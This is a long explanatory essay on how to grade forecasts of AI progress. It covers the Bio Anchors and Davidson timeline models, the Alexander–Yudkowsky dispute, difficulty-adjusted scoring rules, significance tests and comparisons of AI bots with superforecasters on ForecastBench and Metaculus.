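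Some of the evidence had been public. Zvi notes that one of Anthropic's own model reports had estimated six weeks earlier that the speedup was at least 1.5 times, and that another had put the rise in its capabilities index at about 1.7 times the old rate, which METR's work raised to 1.9. An increase from 1.7 to 1.9 can't justify moving a date by a year. METR added an outside check on the company's figures and an estimate of how much of the acceleration came from AI. How much blame the authors deserve depends on how far they should have trusted Anthropic's account before anyone checked it. They had some reason to be cautious, because a company selling AI benefits from reports of rapid progress.

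LEAP is a cleaner test because it can ask the same people the same question with the same deadline. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, like credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, like electricity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average expected level among people who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. We would expect one such rise after nine months of surprisingly fast progress. But if the superforecasters' average rises by a similar amount in each of the next few surveys, adding the next rise to their current average in advance would give a better forecast than theirs.

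## Giving credit for the right parts of a wrong model

When a forecast comes from a model, graders can check the model's inputs against real outcomes before the forecast's milestone arrives. The case people have examined most is Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy and released in 2020 in a post called *Draft report on AI timelines*. It forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Scott Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), gives the results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

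The milestone hasn't clearly arrived, so the forecast is technically still pending. But most forecasters now expect it much sooner than 2052, and several of the model's inputs have proved measurably wrong. People disagree about how much credit the rest of the model deserves.

### From brains to a date

Bio Anchors compares two quantities year by year. The computation needed to train a transformative AI falls as algorithms improve, while the computation that developers can afford rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. A summary in the discussion of *Draft report on AI timelines* explains how the model then reads off a probability for each year *Y*:

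$$P(\text{by } Y) = P\left(\frac{R}{A(Y)} \le F(Y) \cdot M(Y)\right)$$

*R* is the training computation needed with 2020 algorithms, and *A* is how many times more efficient algorithms have become since then. *F* is the computation a dollar buys, and *M* is the budget for the largest training run.

The biological anchors are guesses about *R*. Some estimate how much training a network would need if it did as much computation as a human brain. That estimate depends on whether the AI has to learn tasks that take seconds, hours or years. The largest anchor is the total computation done by all animal brains throughout evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms. According to Epoch AI, Cotra spread 90% of the weight across the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

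Tom Davidson's 2023 model keeps this comparison and adds feedback from AI to AI research. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of all tasks. Davidson's central guess was that going from 20% of tasks to 100% takes 10,000 times as much effective compute. Along the way, AI attracts more investment and does more of the research, so progress speeds up. This moved the median date from 2053, Alexander's later figure for Bio Anchors, to 2043.

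### The report cards

In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs to Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements. Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), applies most of the results to Cotra's report too. These are the growth factors per year:

| | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6 | 10.7 |

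The forecast for effective compute and the measured growth of ordinary computation are both 3.6, which is a coincidence. The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3.

Both models were fairly close on how fast spending would grow and how fast computation would get cheaper. Alexander finds this impressive, since it amounts to predicting the giant data centres of the past few years. Neither model allowed for companies training each AI for longer, which presumably explains most of the shortfall in the first row.

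Cotra based her figure for algorithms mainly on a 2020 study in which Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower than on such a narrow, well-defined problem, so she assumed a halving every two to three years. Alexander argues that she underestimated progress because image classification was by then an easy problem with few big gains left, while researchers at the frontier still had many to find. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this component.

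### How a growth error compounds

Alexander describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and transformative AI as about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, closing the gap takes

$$T = \frac{12}{\log_{10} g} \text{ years}$$

which is 21.6 years at the forecast rate and 11.7 at the measured one. Correcting one input at a time shows where the ten years went:

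| Inputs corrected | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Training computation only | 4.7 | 17.9 |
| Algorithms only | 8.3 | 13.1 |
| Both | 10.7 | 11.7 |

Correcting training computation saves 3.7 years if the grader does it first but only 1.4 if it comes second. The grader can avoid this dependence on order by dividing up the error in logarithms. Algorithms then account for about three-quarters of the error in growth, and training computation for the rest.

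A mistake about the size of the gap changes the forecast date much less. With growth of 3.6 times a year, setting *R* ten times too high delays the date by only 1.8 years. A critic of Alexander on the forum LessWrong points out that an estimate made by multiplying five numbers, each off by a factor of about two in a random direction, is typically off by a factor of less than five. That reasoning works for fixed quantities such as *R*, but an error in a growth rate compounds every year. Cotra's forecast of effective compute would be too low by a factor of 3 after one year, about 700 after six and over 50,000 after ten.

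The calculation is a simplification. Counting 21.6 years from 2020 gives 2041, not 2052, and closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude by 2052 requires average growth of only 2.4 times a year. Crox's write-up gives a similar rate, about 2.5 times a year, for the online version of Davidson's model, and about 12 times a year for reality. At those rates, the gap takes 30 years and 11 years to close, respectively.

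### What Cotra could have known

An input can be a reasonable estimate and still turn out wrong, so a grader should also ask what the evidence supported at the time. Hernandez and Brown found that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year. Using that rate without adjustment would have cut the simplified waiting time from 21.6 years to 18. Cotra's decision to assume slower progress therefore added much less error than Hernandez and Brown's choice of task.

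However, the same study found that halving times for other tasks, mostly harder ones, ranged from six months down to 25 days. A halving every six months is a fourfold improvement each year, which shortens the wait to 11.5 years. A forecaster in 2020 who gave equal weight to annual improvement factors of 1.3, 1.7 and 4 would have put a third of the probability on a date in the early 2030s. The evidence was enough to justify more than a 10% chance by 2031, though it didn't point clearly to the right answer.

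Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, made a similar criticism two years after the report. He thought the model was overconfident because it used single values rather than ranges for algorithmic progress and the price of computation. He also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, though by then he had more data. The blogger Nostalgebraist mostly criticized the report for relying on Moore's law, the long-running trend of cheaper computation, but that reliance turned out not to be the problem. He also noticed that the forecast for algorithms was based on one paper about image classifiers. He deserves credit for spotting the weak input, though not for saying which way it was wrong.

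A second input may be flawed too. To get from brains to AI, Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than a brain. In *Open Thread 422* (2026), Alexander passes on David Schneider-Joseph's objection that the evidence was largely comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. If algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, an estimate that describes a date five years too early or too late would be off by a factor of less than four. If they improve threefold a year, it would be off by a factor of more than 200. The slow growth rate therefore made this weakness look harmless, and Alexander wondered whether everyone had missed it.

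### Did the errors cancel?

A model can give a good answer because two bad inputs offset each other. The simplest test is to remove or correct one and see whether the answer gets worse.

Alexander did this with the anchors in Cotra's model. He thinks the most plausible one is a human brain that can handle tasks lasting hours to days. Keeping only that anchor barely changes the model's dates, because the very high and very low anchors balance each other. He isn't sure whether this means the method worked or Cotra was lucky.

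The LessWrong critic thinks the report's strange anchors should make us distrust the whole exercise. He imagines an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5%, with one tail of the forecast coming from the return of Christ and the other from aliens sharing their technology. Nobody would be reassured to hear that the tails cancel. The analogy is a poor argument against the median, since Alexander's test shows that the median doesn't depend on the strange anchors. It is a better argument against the report's range of dates, because the extreme anchors help determine how wide that range is. A grader therefore shouldn't give Cotra much credit for the width, even if the outcome falls inside the range.

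*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces this kind of forecast back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared computers with the number of operations a brain performs each second. In 1988 Moravec predicted AGI in 2010. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used the same approach and predicted it in the late 2020s. Their method ignored the computation needed for training, which is now vastly more than it takes to run a brain-sized network for a second. If AGI arrives in the late 2020s, Kurzweil and Legg will have beaten Cotra by more than twenty years with a cruder model, and anyone who judges forecasts only by the final date will have to rank them first.

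### Alexander against Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, attacked Bio Anchors in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the amount of computation a brain uses is no more useful for predicting the first AGI than the 20 watts of power it uses. Because researchers keep looking for methods that need less computation, he thought an estimate based on today's methods would be too high. He expected them to find an approach that "eats computing power in a different way".

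Yudkowsky also suspected that the model had enough adjustable inputs to produce whatever date sounded respectable. Cotra's median in 2020 was about 2050, which fits Platt's law, an old joke that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. If he was right, crediting the inputs one by one would be a mistake, because Cotra might have offset a faster estimate of algorithmic progress by changing another input. Alexander looked into this and became less convinced, partly because Cotra had so few studies to choose from. Fitting the inputs to a date also seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Cotra's most debatable adjustment, slowing the study's rate, moves the simplified date by less than four years.

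In the retrospective, Alexander credits the report for its structure and most of its inputs. AI did improve mainly through more computation, and better algorithms did act roughly as a multiplier on it. He blames the wrong date on one badly wrong input, along with a few smaller errors in the same direction. The LessWrong critic replies that a forecast should be judged by whether it was correct, and that Yudkowsky's was much better. Yudkowsky agrees that the report deserves no credit for its length and apparent rigour. But his own standard includes both final accuracy and the validity of each step in the argument, so he can't object to checking the steps.

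The steps in Yudkowsky's own argument have a mixed record. He was right about the direction of the error. His reason was that some new method would upset the calculation, and the obvious candidate is test-time compute, letting a model reason at length before it answers. Alexander thinks it visibly bent the trend in time horizons, but too little to count as the paradigm shift he took Yudkowsky to be predicting. The LessWrong critic disagrees, pointing out that progress continued even though GPT-5 used at most about ten times the training computation of GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about a hundred times their predecessor's.

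Yudkowsky has since said that reasoning models and the training behind them were exactly the sort of thing he meant. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* partly supports him. It says that even a small shift within deep learning would upset Cotra's calculation if it made costs halve faster than every two years. Algorithms improving threefold a year halve costs about every seven and a half months, so something easily passed that threshold.

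But the threefold rate describes progress before reasoning models. Crox used it in early 2025 and treated any extra gain from them as a separate possibility. Even without that gain, ordinary improvements to algorithms were enough to make the Bio Anchors forecast too slow. That fits Alexander's diagnosis of a wrong input better than Yudkowsky's claim that the model measured the wrong thing.

The correction also weakens one of Yudkowsky's best objections. He calculated from the report's figures that algorithms had become only about 50 times more efficient since 2006, which absurdly implied that 2006 methods could match the AI of 2021 with 50 times the computation. If efficiency instead triples each year, the factor over those fifteen years is about 14 million, which is not obviously absurd. It is still doubtful that 2006 methods could have made use of so much computation at all.

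Yudkowsky's directional argument would also have been wrong in 1988. If engineers always find methods that need less computation than biology does, Moravec's date of 2010 should have been too late, but it was too early. An imaginary opponent in the dialogue raises this objection, and Yudkowsky admits that it has some weight. He answers that the right response to Moravec was "I don't know". That is reasonable, but it makes it harder to treat the same argument as a successful forecast in 2021.

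### How much did Yudkowsky risk?

Cotra published a probability for every year, but Yudkowsky declined to, saying only that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050. How much better his forecast was than Cotra's therefore depends on a number he didn't give.

Suppose Yudkowsky meant a median of 2040. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, puts the original results at about 15% by 2036 and 50% by 2050, which suggests roughly 25% by 2040. If transformative AI arrives by then, Yudkowsky gave that outcome twice the probability Cotra did, a lead of one bit on the logarithmic score. We could also infer his forecast from a half-serious bet he made with the economist Bryan Caplan, at about even odds, on whether AI would end the world before 2030. If we treat that as a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2030, and it arrives by then, he gave that outcome at least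 five times the probability Cotra did. If it doesn't, he gave the actual outcome only a little over half the probability she did.

If a forecast gets the direction right but gives no numbers, its author can decide later how accurate it was. In his dialogue, Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't want to speed up AI, so he wouldn't mention a technique he thought was promising. He has said that he saw reasoning models coming and kept quiet for this reason. That may well be true, but a grader can't give credit for a prediction nobody could read. He could have left a sealed, dated copy with someone trustworthy.

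Karnofsky defends Cotra's report in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, arguing that it is useful for setting limits on the date rather than naming it. If 2052 is a rough latest date, an arrival in 2028 is consistent with it. Karnofsky made this argument long before the retrospectives, so it isn't an after-the-fact excuse. But Cotra says the report's probabilities were close to her own overall view at the time, so people were entitled to use them as a forecast, and that forecast put too little probability on early dates.

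The report also helped some readers in a way that its median doesn't reflect. One early reviewer in the discussion of *Draft report on AI timelines* recommended the framework to everyone, while arguing that *R* should be lower and might fall faster than Cotra projected. Another reader reported that they put different values into the model, got a date around 2030, and moved their own forecast there from around 2050. Yudkowsky's essay gave readers a reason to expect an earlier date, but no calculation they could redo with their own values.

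### Prediction and repair

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 when Crox puts in the measured growth rates. This makes the structure look very good, since one set of corrections seems to turn a bad forecast into a plausible one. But Crox changed two things:

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original online settings | about 2040 |
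| Measured growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower computation requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The 2030 figure is the average of three scenarios that include both changes, with dates ranging from 2026 to 2035. The measured growth rates account for only about half of the shift.

For the second change, Crox assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, within a range of 1% to 10%. He then worked out how much more effective compute full automation would need, which lowered the requirement by a factor of 5,000. He admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with evidence.

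Philosophers of science distinguish prediction from accommodation, which means adjusting a theory to fit facts already known. Accommodation is weaker evidence because there are usually many ways to make a theory fit. In the simplified version of Bio Anchors, growth of 10.7 times a year closes a gap of twelve orders of magnitude by about 2031. Someone who wanted a date of 2030 could instead have kept Cotra's growth rate of 3.6 times a year and shrunk the gap to 5.6 orders of magnitude. The two explanations give nearly the same date, but at least one of them must be wrong.

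Putting the measured growth rate into the model is a fair test of its structure, because Epoch AI estimated that rate from the history of AI systems, without reference to any arrival date. The lower requirement is closer to a convenient adjustment, since Crox chose it when many people had already moved their dates to around 2030. The 2030 date is itself a forecast, so when Alexander says the corrected date "matches the current vibes", he is comparing it with other forecasts rather than with an outcome.

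A repaired model can earn new credit by predicting things its author doesn't yet know. In Crox's central scenario, from February 2025, the revenue of the leading AI companies grew between three and ten times that year, and the actual growth was about 4.8-fold. In the same scenario, AI's help with research barely affected the pace of progress in 2026 or 2027, and the sharp acceleration came in 2028. But METR found an acceleration at Anthropic that had begun by October 2026, and tentatively attributed it mostly to AI. If that holds at other companies, the repaired model is still too slow, and the error is now in the feedback from AI to AI research that Davidson had added to Cotra's model.

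## Assessing a forecaster over many questions

People who rank forecasts usually want to know whom to trust next time, so they need to turn many results into one judgement of a person, group or machine. The simplest method is to count successes. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025. By its own grading, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses, which gives a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

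We can't judge much from either figure without knowing how hard the predictions were. Getting 33 hits would be an astonishing record if each prediction had a 20% chance of coming true, since we would expect about 14, but a poor one if each had a 70% chance, since we would expect about 48. The authors say that most of their predictions were of unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. They may be right, but they didn't publish probabilities.

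A hit rate also treats all misses alike. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. That was a miss, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

### Why hard questions look like poor skill

Probabilities help but don't remove the problem. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is the square of the gap between the forecaster's probability and the event's true probability *p*, plus *p*(1 − *p*), which depends only on the event. Suppose Mara answers questions with a true probability of 50% and says 50% each time. Nobody could do better on those questions, and Mara's expected score is 0.25. Jon answers questions with a true probability of 95% and says 80% each time. Jon's expected score is better, at 0.07, despite being 15 percentage points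 off on every question.

Real differences in difficulty between questions are just as large. In a comparison of seven AI models, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores to the questions and 0.5% to the models.

In 2023 the forecasting website Metaculus reported that its community's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes/no questions about AI. Critics had called the performance "near chance", since anyone can get 0.25 by always saying 50%. Metaculus replied that even if the community's probabilities had been perfectly calibrated, the score would have been worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

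That is a good defence of the community's calibration, but it doesn't show that the community knew much about AI. Always saying 50% is an easy baseline to beat. Metaculus says that about 70% of the questions on its main site resolve "no". If the AI questions did too, someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21, almost as good as the community. The site's weighted combination of the forecasts did better, with 0.182.

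The argument about calibration suggests a simple check, which *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* describes. A forecaster who says *q* implicitly expects a Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*), so a grader can average these expected scores and compare the result with the actual average. A much higher actual score suggests overconfidence. However, someone who says 50% to everything expects 0.25 and gets exactly 0.25, so the check can't distinguish knowledge from cautious ignorance.

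### Four ways to adjust for difficulty

The oldest remedy is to compare the forecaster with a baseline forecast on the same questions:

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{B_{forecaster}}{B_{baseline}}$$

A forecaster with a score of 0.168 has a skill of 33% against a baseline of always saying 50%, but only 20% against a baseline that scores 0.21. For AI benchmarks, "the trend continues" is a better baseline than "no change", which is too easy to beat when benchmark scores rise every year. But changing the baseline doesn't make different question sets comparable. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments whose events happen at different rates.

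Another remedy is to use the other forecasters as the baseline. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines a peer score as the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's. If *n* people answer and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that person *i* gave to what happened,

$$\text{Peer}_i = 100\left(\ln p_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \ln p_j\right)$$

If three people give 80%, 50% and 20% to an event that happens, their peer scores are +93, +22 and −115. The scores always add up to zero, so a forecaster's score depends on who else took part. Someone of average ability can get high peer scores by entering a tournament where the other forecasters are weak.

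Standardised scores also use the other forecasters, but allow for how much they disagreed. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the average Brier score on the question and divides by the standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{B - \bar{B}_{question}}{s_{question}}$$

ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, needed a method for forecasters who had answered different questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe its difficulty-adjusted Brier score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

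$$B_{adjusted} = B - \gamma + \bar{\gamma}$$

Here γ is the question's difficulty, and the last term is the average difficulty. For questions taken from prediction markets, γ is the Brier score of the market price. Suppose the market price is 60%, a forecaster gives 70%, and the event happens. The market's score is 0.16 and the forecaster's is 0.09, an improvement of 0.07. On an easier question, the market price is 95%, the forecaster gives 93%, and the event happens. The forecaster's score of 0.005 is much better than on the first question, but slightly worse than the market's.

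ForecastBench also generates questions from datasets, such as whether an interest rate will rise, and these questions have no market price. It treats each score on them as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question, and estimates all the numbers together. Two forecasters who answered none of the same questions can then be compared through others who share questions with both.

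The institute tested several methods on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, the resulting rankings correlated with the true one at 0.91 for difficulty-adjusted scores, 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores.

### Skipped questions and late arrivals

Forecasters can improve an average Brier score by avoiding hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that someone with an average of *p*(1 − *p*) should skip every event with a probability between *p* and 1 − *p*. With an average of 0.16, that means skipping all events with probabilities between 20% and 80%, even when the forecaster knows the exact probability.

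Averaging scores relative to the crowd doesn't solve this. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows it won't happen, answering 0% beats the crowd by only 0.0025. A forecaster who usually wins by 0.05 would lower their average by answering.

Adding up relative scores instead creates the opposite problem, because it rewards copying. Suppose one person says 20% and another says 80%. Whatever happens, their Brier scores average 0.34. A third person who knows nothing can submit the average forecast, 50%, and get a better score, 0.25. Sempere and Lawsen show that copying the average never does worse than leaving the question blank.

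Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by the sum of their peer scores and gives zero for skipped questions. Since zero is the average score, skipping questions hurts good forecasters and helps bad ones. In a spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasting bots, one bot answered only 51 of the 297 questions and came 41st, though Metaculus notes that the bot's average score would have put it in the top five. Metaculus also often hides the community's forecast at first to prevent copying.

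Standardised scores can exaggerate small differences when forecasters nearly agree. If everyone says between 94% and 96%, a two-point gap can count as much as a forty-point gap on a question where forecasters disagree widely. Someone who answers many such near-unanimous questions and skips the rest may get an extreme score from trivial differences.

Late entrants have more information, so any method that uses only final forecasts gives them an unfair advantage. Metaculus usually averages each score over a question's whole life and counts zero for the time before the first forecast, so someone who averages 60 points over the last tenth of the period gets 6. In one-off surveys, graders can compare people with others who answered at about the same time, as the AI Futures Project did for those who answered before and after OpenAI announced o3.

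ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price from ten days before the deadline, but its difficulty adjustment uses the price on the deadline itself. On questions with both prices, Dominus finds Brier scores of 0.084 for the earlier price and 0.077 for the deadline price. Forecasters who rely on the price they were given therefore start with a disadvantage of about 0.008.

The benchmark discourages skipping by filling missing forecasts with 50%, but scores still depend on the mix of questions. Dominus finds that when the market's error rises by a given amount, the average forecaster's rises by only two-thirds as much. Forecasters who face more questions on which the market's error is large will therefore look better, even after the adjustment.

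### Testing whether a lead is real

Even when a fair method puts one forecaster ahead of another, the lead may be luck. MacKay gives a quick check for yes/no questions. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the difference between their average Brier scores over *N* independent questions has a standard deviation of at most δ/√*N*. If their probabilities differ by 10 points, the standard deviation over 100 questions is at most 0.01, so a lead above 0.02 is unlikely to be luck. Over 11 questions, the lead would have to be above about 0.06 to be as unlikely.

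MacKay applied this to a World Cup forecasting contest in his university department. He won in 2010 by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concluded that he had probably been lucky.

The Diebold–Mariano test, which two economists published in 1995, estimates the uncertainty from the scores themselves:

1. Score both forecasters on each question with the same rule, and subtract one score from the other.
2. Average the differences.
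3. Estimate the standard error of that average from how much the differences vary.
4. Divide the average by its standard error. If the forecasters are equally good, a result beyond about 2 in either direction should occur only 5% of the time.

In symbols, with an average difference *d̄* over *n* questions,

$$DM = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{V/n}}, \qquad V = c_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1} c_k$$

Here *c*<sub>0</sub> is the variance of the differences, and *c<sub>k</sub>* is the covariance between differences *k* periods apart. The sum is needed because forecasts made *h* periods ahead overlap, so the same surprise can affect several in a row. With independent questions, *V* is just the variance.

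In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters (Pros) with a team of ten bots on 99 shared questions, using the simple version of this calculation for independent questions. The Pros led by an average of 1.25 points. The differences had a standard deviation of about 18 points, so the standard error was 1.8 points and the lead was 0.7 standard errors. If the teams were equally good, the Pros would lead by at least this much about a quarter of the time. A year earlier, Metaculus had found that the Pros led by 20 points over 93 questions. That lead was about 4.6 standard errors, which is very hard to attribute to luck.

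Such tests are reliable only with many outcomes. *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection* (Frazier and Poskitt, 2025) proposes an alternative that checks the evidence as each outcome arrives and stops when the evidence is strong enough. Repeating an ordinary test after every outcome would make a false positive much more likely.

### Eleven questions that are worth about two

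The answers to questions about AI progress share an underlying cause, which is how quickly models improve. If models improve quickly, scores rise on software, computer-use and cybersecurity benchmarks in the same year, and company revenue probably rises too. A forecaster who expected fast progress will then beat a more cautious rival on nearly every question because of a single correct judgment about the pace of progress.

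If every pair of questions has the same correlation ρ, the effective number of independent questions is

$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The AI Digest survey for 2025 had 11 questions. If the differences between two forecasters' scores had, for illustration, a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the 11 would be equivalent to 11/(1 + 10 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent questions. Adding more of the same kind would hardly help, since a hundred would be equivalent to just under 2. At a correlation of 0.1, the 11 would be equivalent to 5.5. The actual correlation varies between pairs of forecasters and is hard to estimate from a single year.

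The Diebold–Mariano test doesn't detect this problem in a one-year survey, because a surprise that affects all the questions shifts all the differences together, so they still look consistent with one another. With 11 questions and a correlation of 0.5, the simple version of the test makes the ratio about 3.5 times too large, so a ratio of 2, which looks significant, should be about 0.6.

Metaculus gives some related questions less weight in its bot tournaments. When it removed the weights, the top ten bots were the same, except that the eighth and tenth swapped places. But weighting doesn't add evidence from years that haven't happened yet. A stricter method would treat each year's AI questions as one observation, so someone who has forecast benchmarks every year since 2021 would have only about five observations. Questions on other subjects, such as regulation or chip exports, add more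 independent evidence, though they test somewhat different knowledge.

### Luck at the top of a leaderboard

A forecaster can also come first by luck when many people take part. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions. The contestants' typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. Comparisons between two contestants worked fairly well. For example, a contestant typically off by 10 points beat one typically off by 15 in 78% of tournaments. But the winner was most often around the 100th best contestant, and the most accurate contestants never won.

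For example, if the true probability is 50% on each of 100 questions, a perfect forecaster says 50% every time and gets a total Brier score of exactly 25, however the questions resolve. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, so they have roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Among hundreds of such people, the luckiest will score about 23.

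The paradox weakens if nobody is close to perfect, as is surely true of forecasts of AI progress. When Aldous raised everyone's typical error by 15 points, better forecasters won more often, though less reliably than one might expect. Contestants in the simulation also make independent errors. Real forecasters read the same news and share mistakes, so whole groups tend to get lucky together. After a fast year, people who expected fast progress will fill the top of an AI leaderboard, whether or not they had good reasons. First place among 413 people on the survey's eleven questions is therefore weak evidence of being the best forecaster.

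Even 297 questions may not be enough to identify a winner. The top ten of the 173 bots in the spring tournament had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, with 95% intervals about 8.5 points wide, and Metaculus concluded that no bot was clearly ahead.

Prizes for first place make the results depend more on luck. MacKay explains that people in second or third place can improve their chances of winning by making extreme forecasts near the end. After his department switched to the logarithmic score, some players did this and finished with a score of minus infinity.

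The best check is whether the same forecasters do well again. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that four of the top ten in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, two humans and two AI systems, were in the top ten again partway through the summer Cup. The contest has hundreds of entrants, but most answer few questions, so four repeats are weaker evidence of skill than they seem. Only 42 forecasters took part in most of the autumn 2025 Cup, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. If the later Cups were similar, chance alone would put two or three of the same names in both top tens.

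A grader can allow for luck by moving every score toward the average. If luck accounts for half the variance in scores, the best guess is that the leader will be half as far above average next time.

### Have AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters?

These problems arose together in a 2026 dispute over whether AI systems could match superforecasters, in which most of the evidence came from ForecastBench. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already described an AI system whose ForecastBench results were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. The benchmark's makers still ranked superforecasters above every AI system on their leaderboard and projected that AI would match them in late 2026 or 2027.

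Astral Codex Ten revived the question in July with reports of bots making large profits, including one that had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market. These reports are selected for success, like the top of a leaderboard, because people whose bots lost money rarely mention them. The post concluded that the best humans and the best bots were too close to tell apart.

Later that month, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems no longer differed significantly from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi, had overtaken the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi and about 0.15 for xAI and Google DeepMind. These results don't show that the forecasters are equal, only that the data can't rule it out. The institute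 also warned that its superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024 and that the comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected to the comparison. Hatch points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newer AI systems and the superforecasters forecast none of the same questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, though they normally discuss questions in teams, and hardly updated their forecasts. It also argues that many of the market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, require little of the judgement its clients pay for.

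The company has a commercial interest in the answer because it owns the "Superforecaster" trademark and is developing its own AI forecasting tools. Its objections about the benchmark still stand, because anyone can check them and the institute had already acknowledged some. Its statement that AI hasn't matched superforecasters in its client work deserves less weight, since outsiders can't check it and the company calls the sample small.

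Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying market prices. Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

$$\text{Brier Index} = 100\left(1 - \sqrt{B}\right)$$

Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50. Dominus calculates that submitting the market price as the forecast would score about 70.9 on market questions. The benchmark's own models score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so copying the price exactly would score higher. Superforecasters, who also saw the prices, score 75.6, and Cassi's system scores 76.6.

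Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both did significantly better than the price, and Dominus accepts those results because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, whose system the institute singled out for scoring well on largely the same data.

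The scoring method can also make scores from different months incomparable. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, though none of their forecasts had changed, because the average difficulty used in the adjustment rose as new questions resolved. This shift affects everyone's index on market questions but doesn't change their order.

The overall ranking can change because ForecastBench averages the index for market questions with the index for dataset questions. Suppose one forecaster has Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.16 on the two types, and another has 0.09 and 0.10. The second has the better average Brier score (0.095 against 0.10), but the first has the better average index (70 against 69.2), because taking the square root gives extra credit for a very low score. The projected date of parity also moved, from March to May 2027, when Kučinskas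 and colleagues replaced the Brier score with the index, because a straight trend on one scale is curved on the other.

Metaculus's spring contest avoids many of these difficulties because both teams answered the same 99 questions, but the ranking still depends on the type of question. The bots trailed by 2.5 points on yes/no questions and 5 points on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.5 on numerical ones. If the contest had included only yes/no and numerical questions, in equal numbers, the bots would have led by about half a point, although these samples are small.

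Counting wins would have given the Pros a clear victory, since they did better on 64% of the questions. If the two teams were equally good, the Pros would do that well less than 1% of the time. But when the bots won a question, they won by larger margins, which a count of wins ignores. A forecaster can win most questions by being slightly more extreme than a rival and then lose badly on the few surprises, so the average score is the better guide. Nine of the ten Pros also finished above every individual bot, though the two teams were close.

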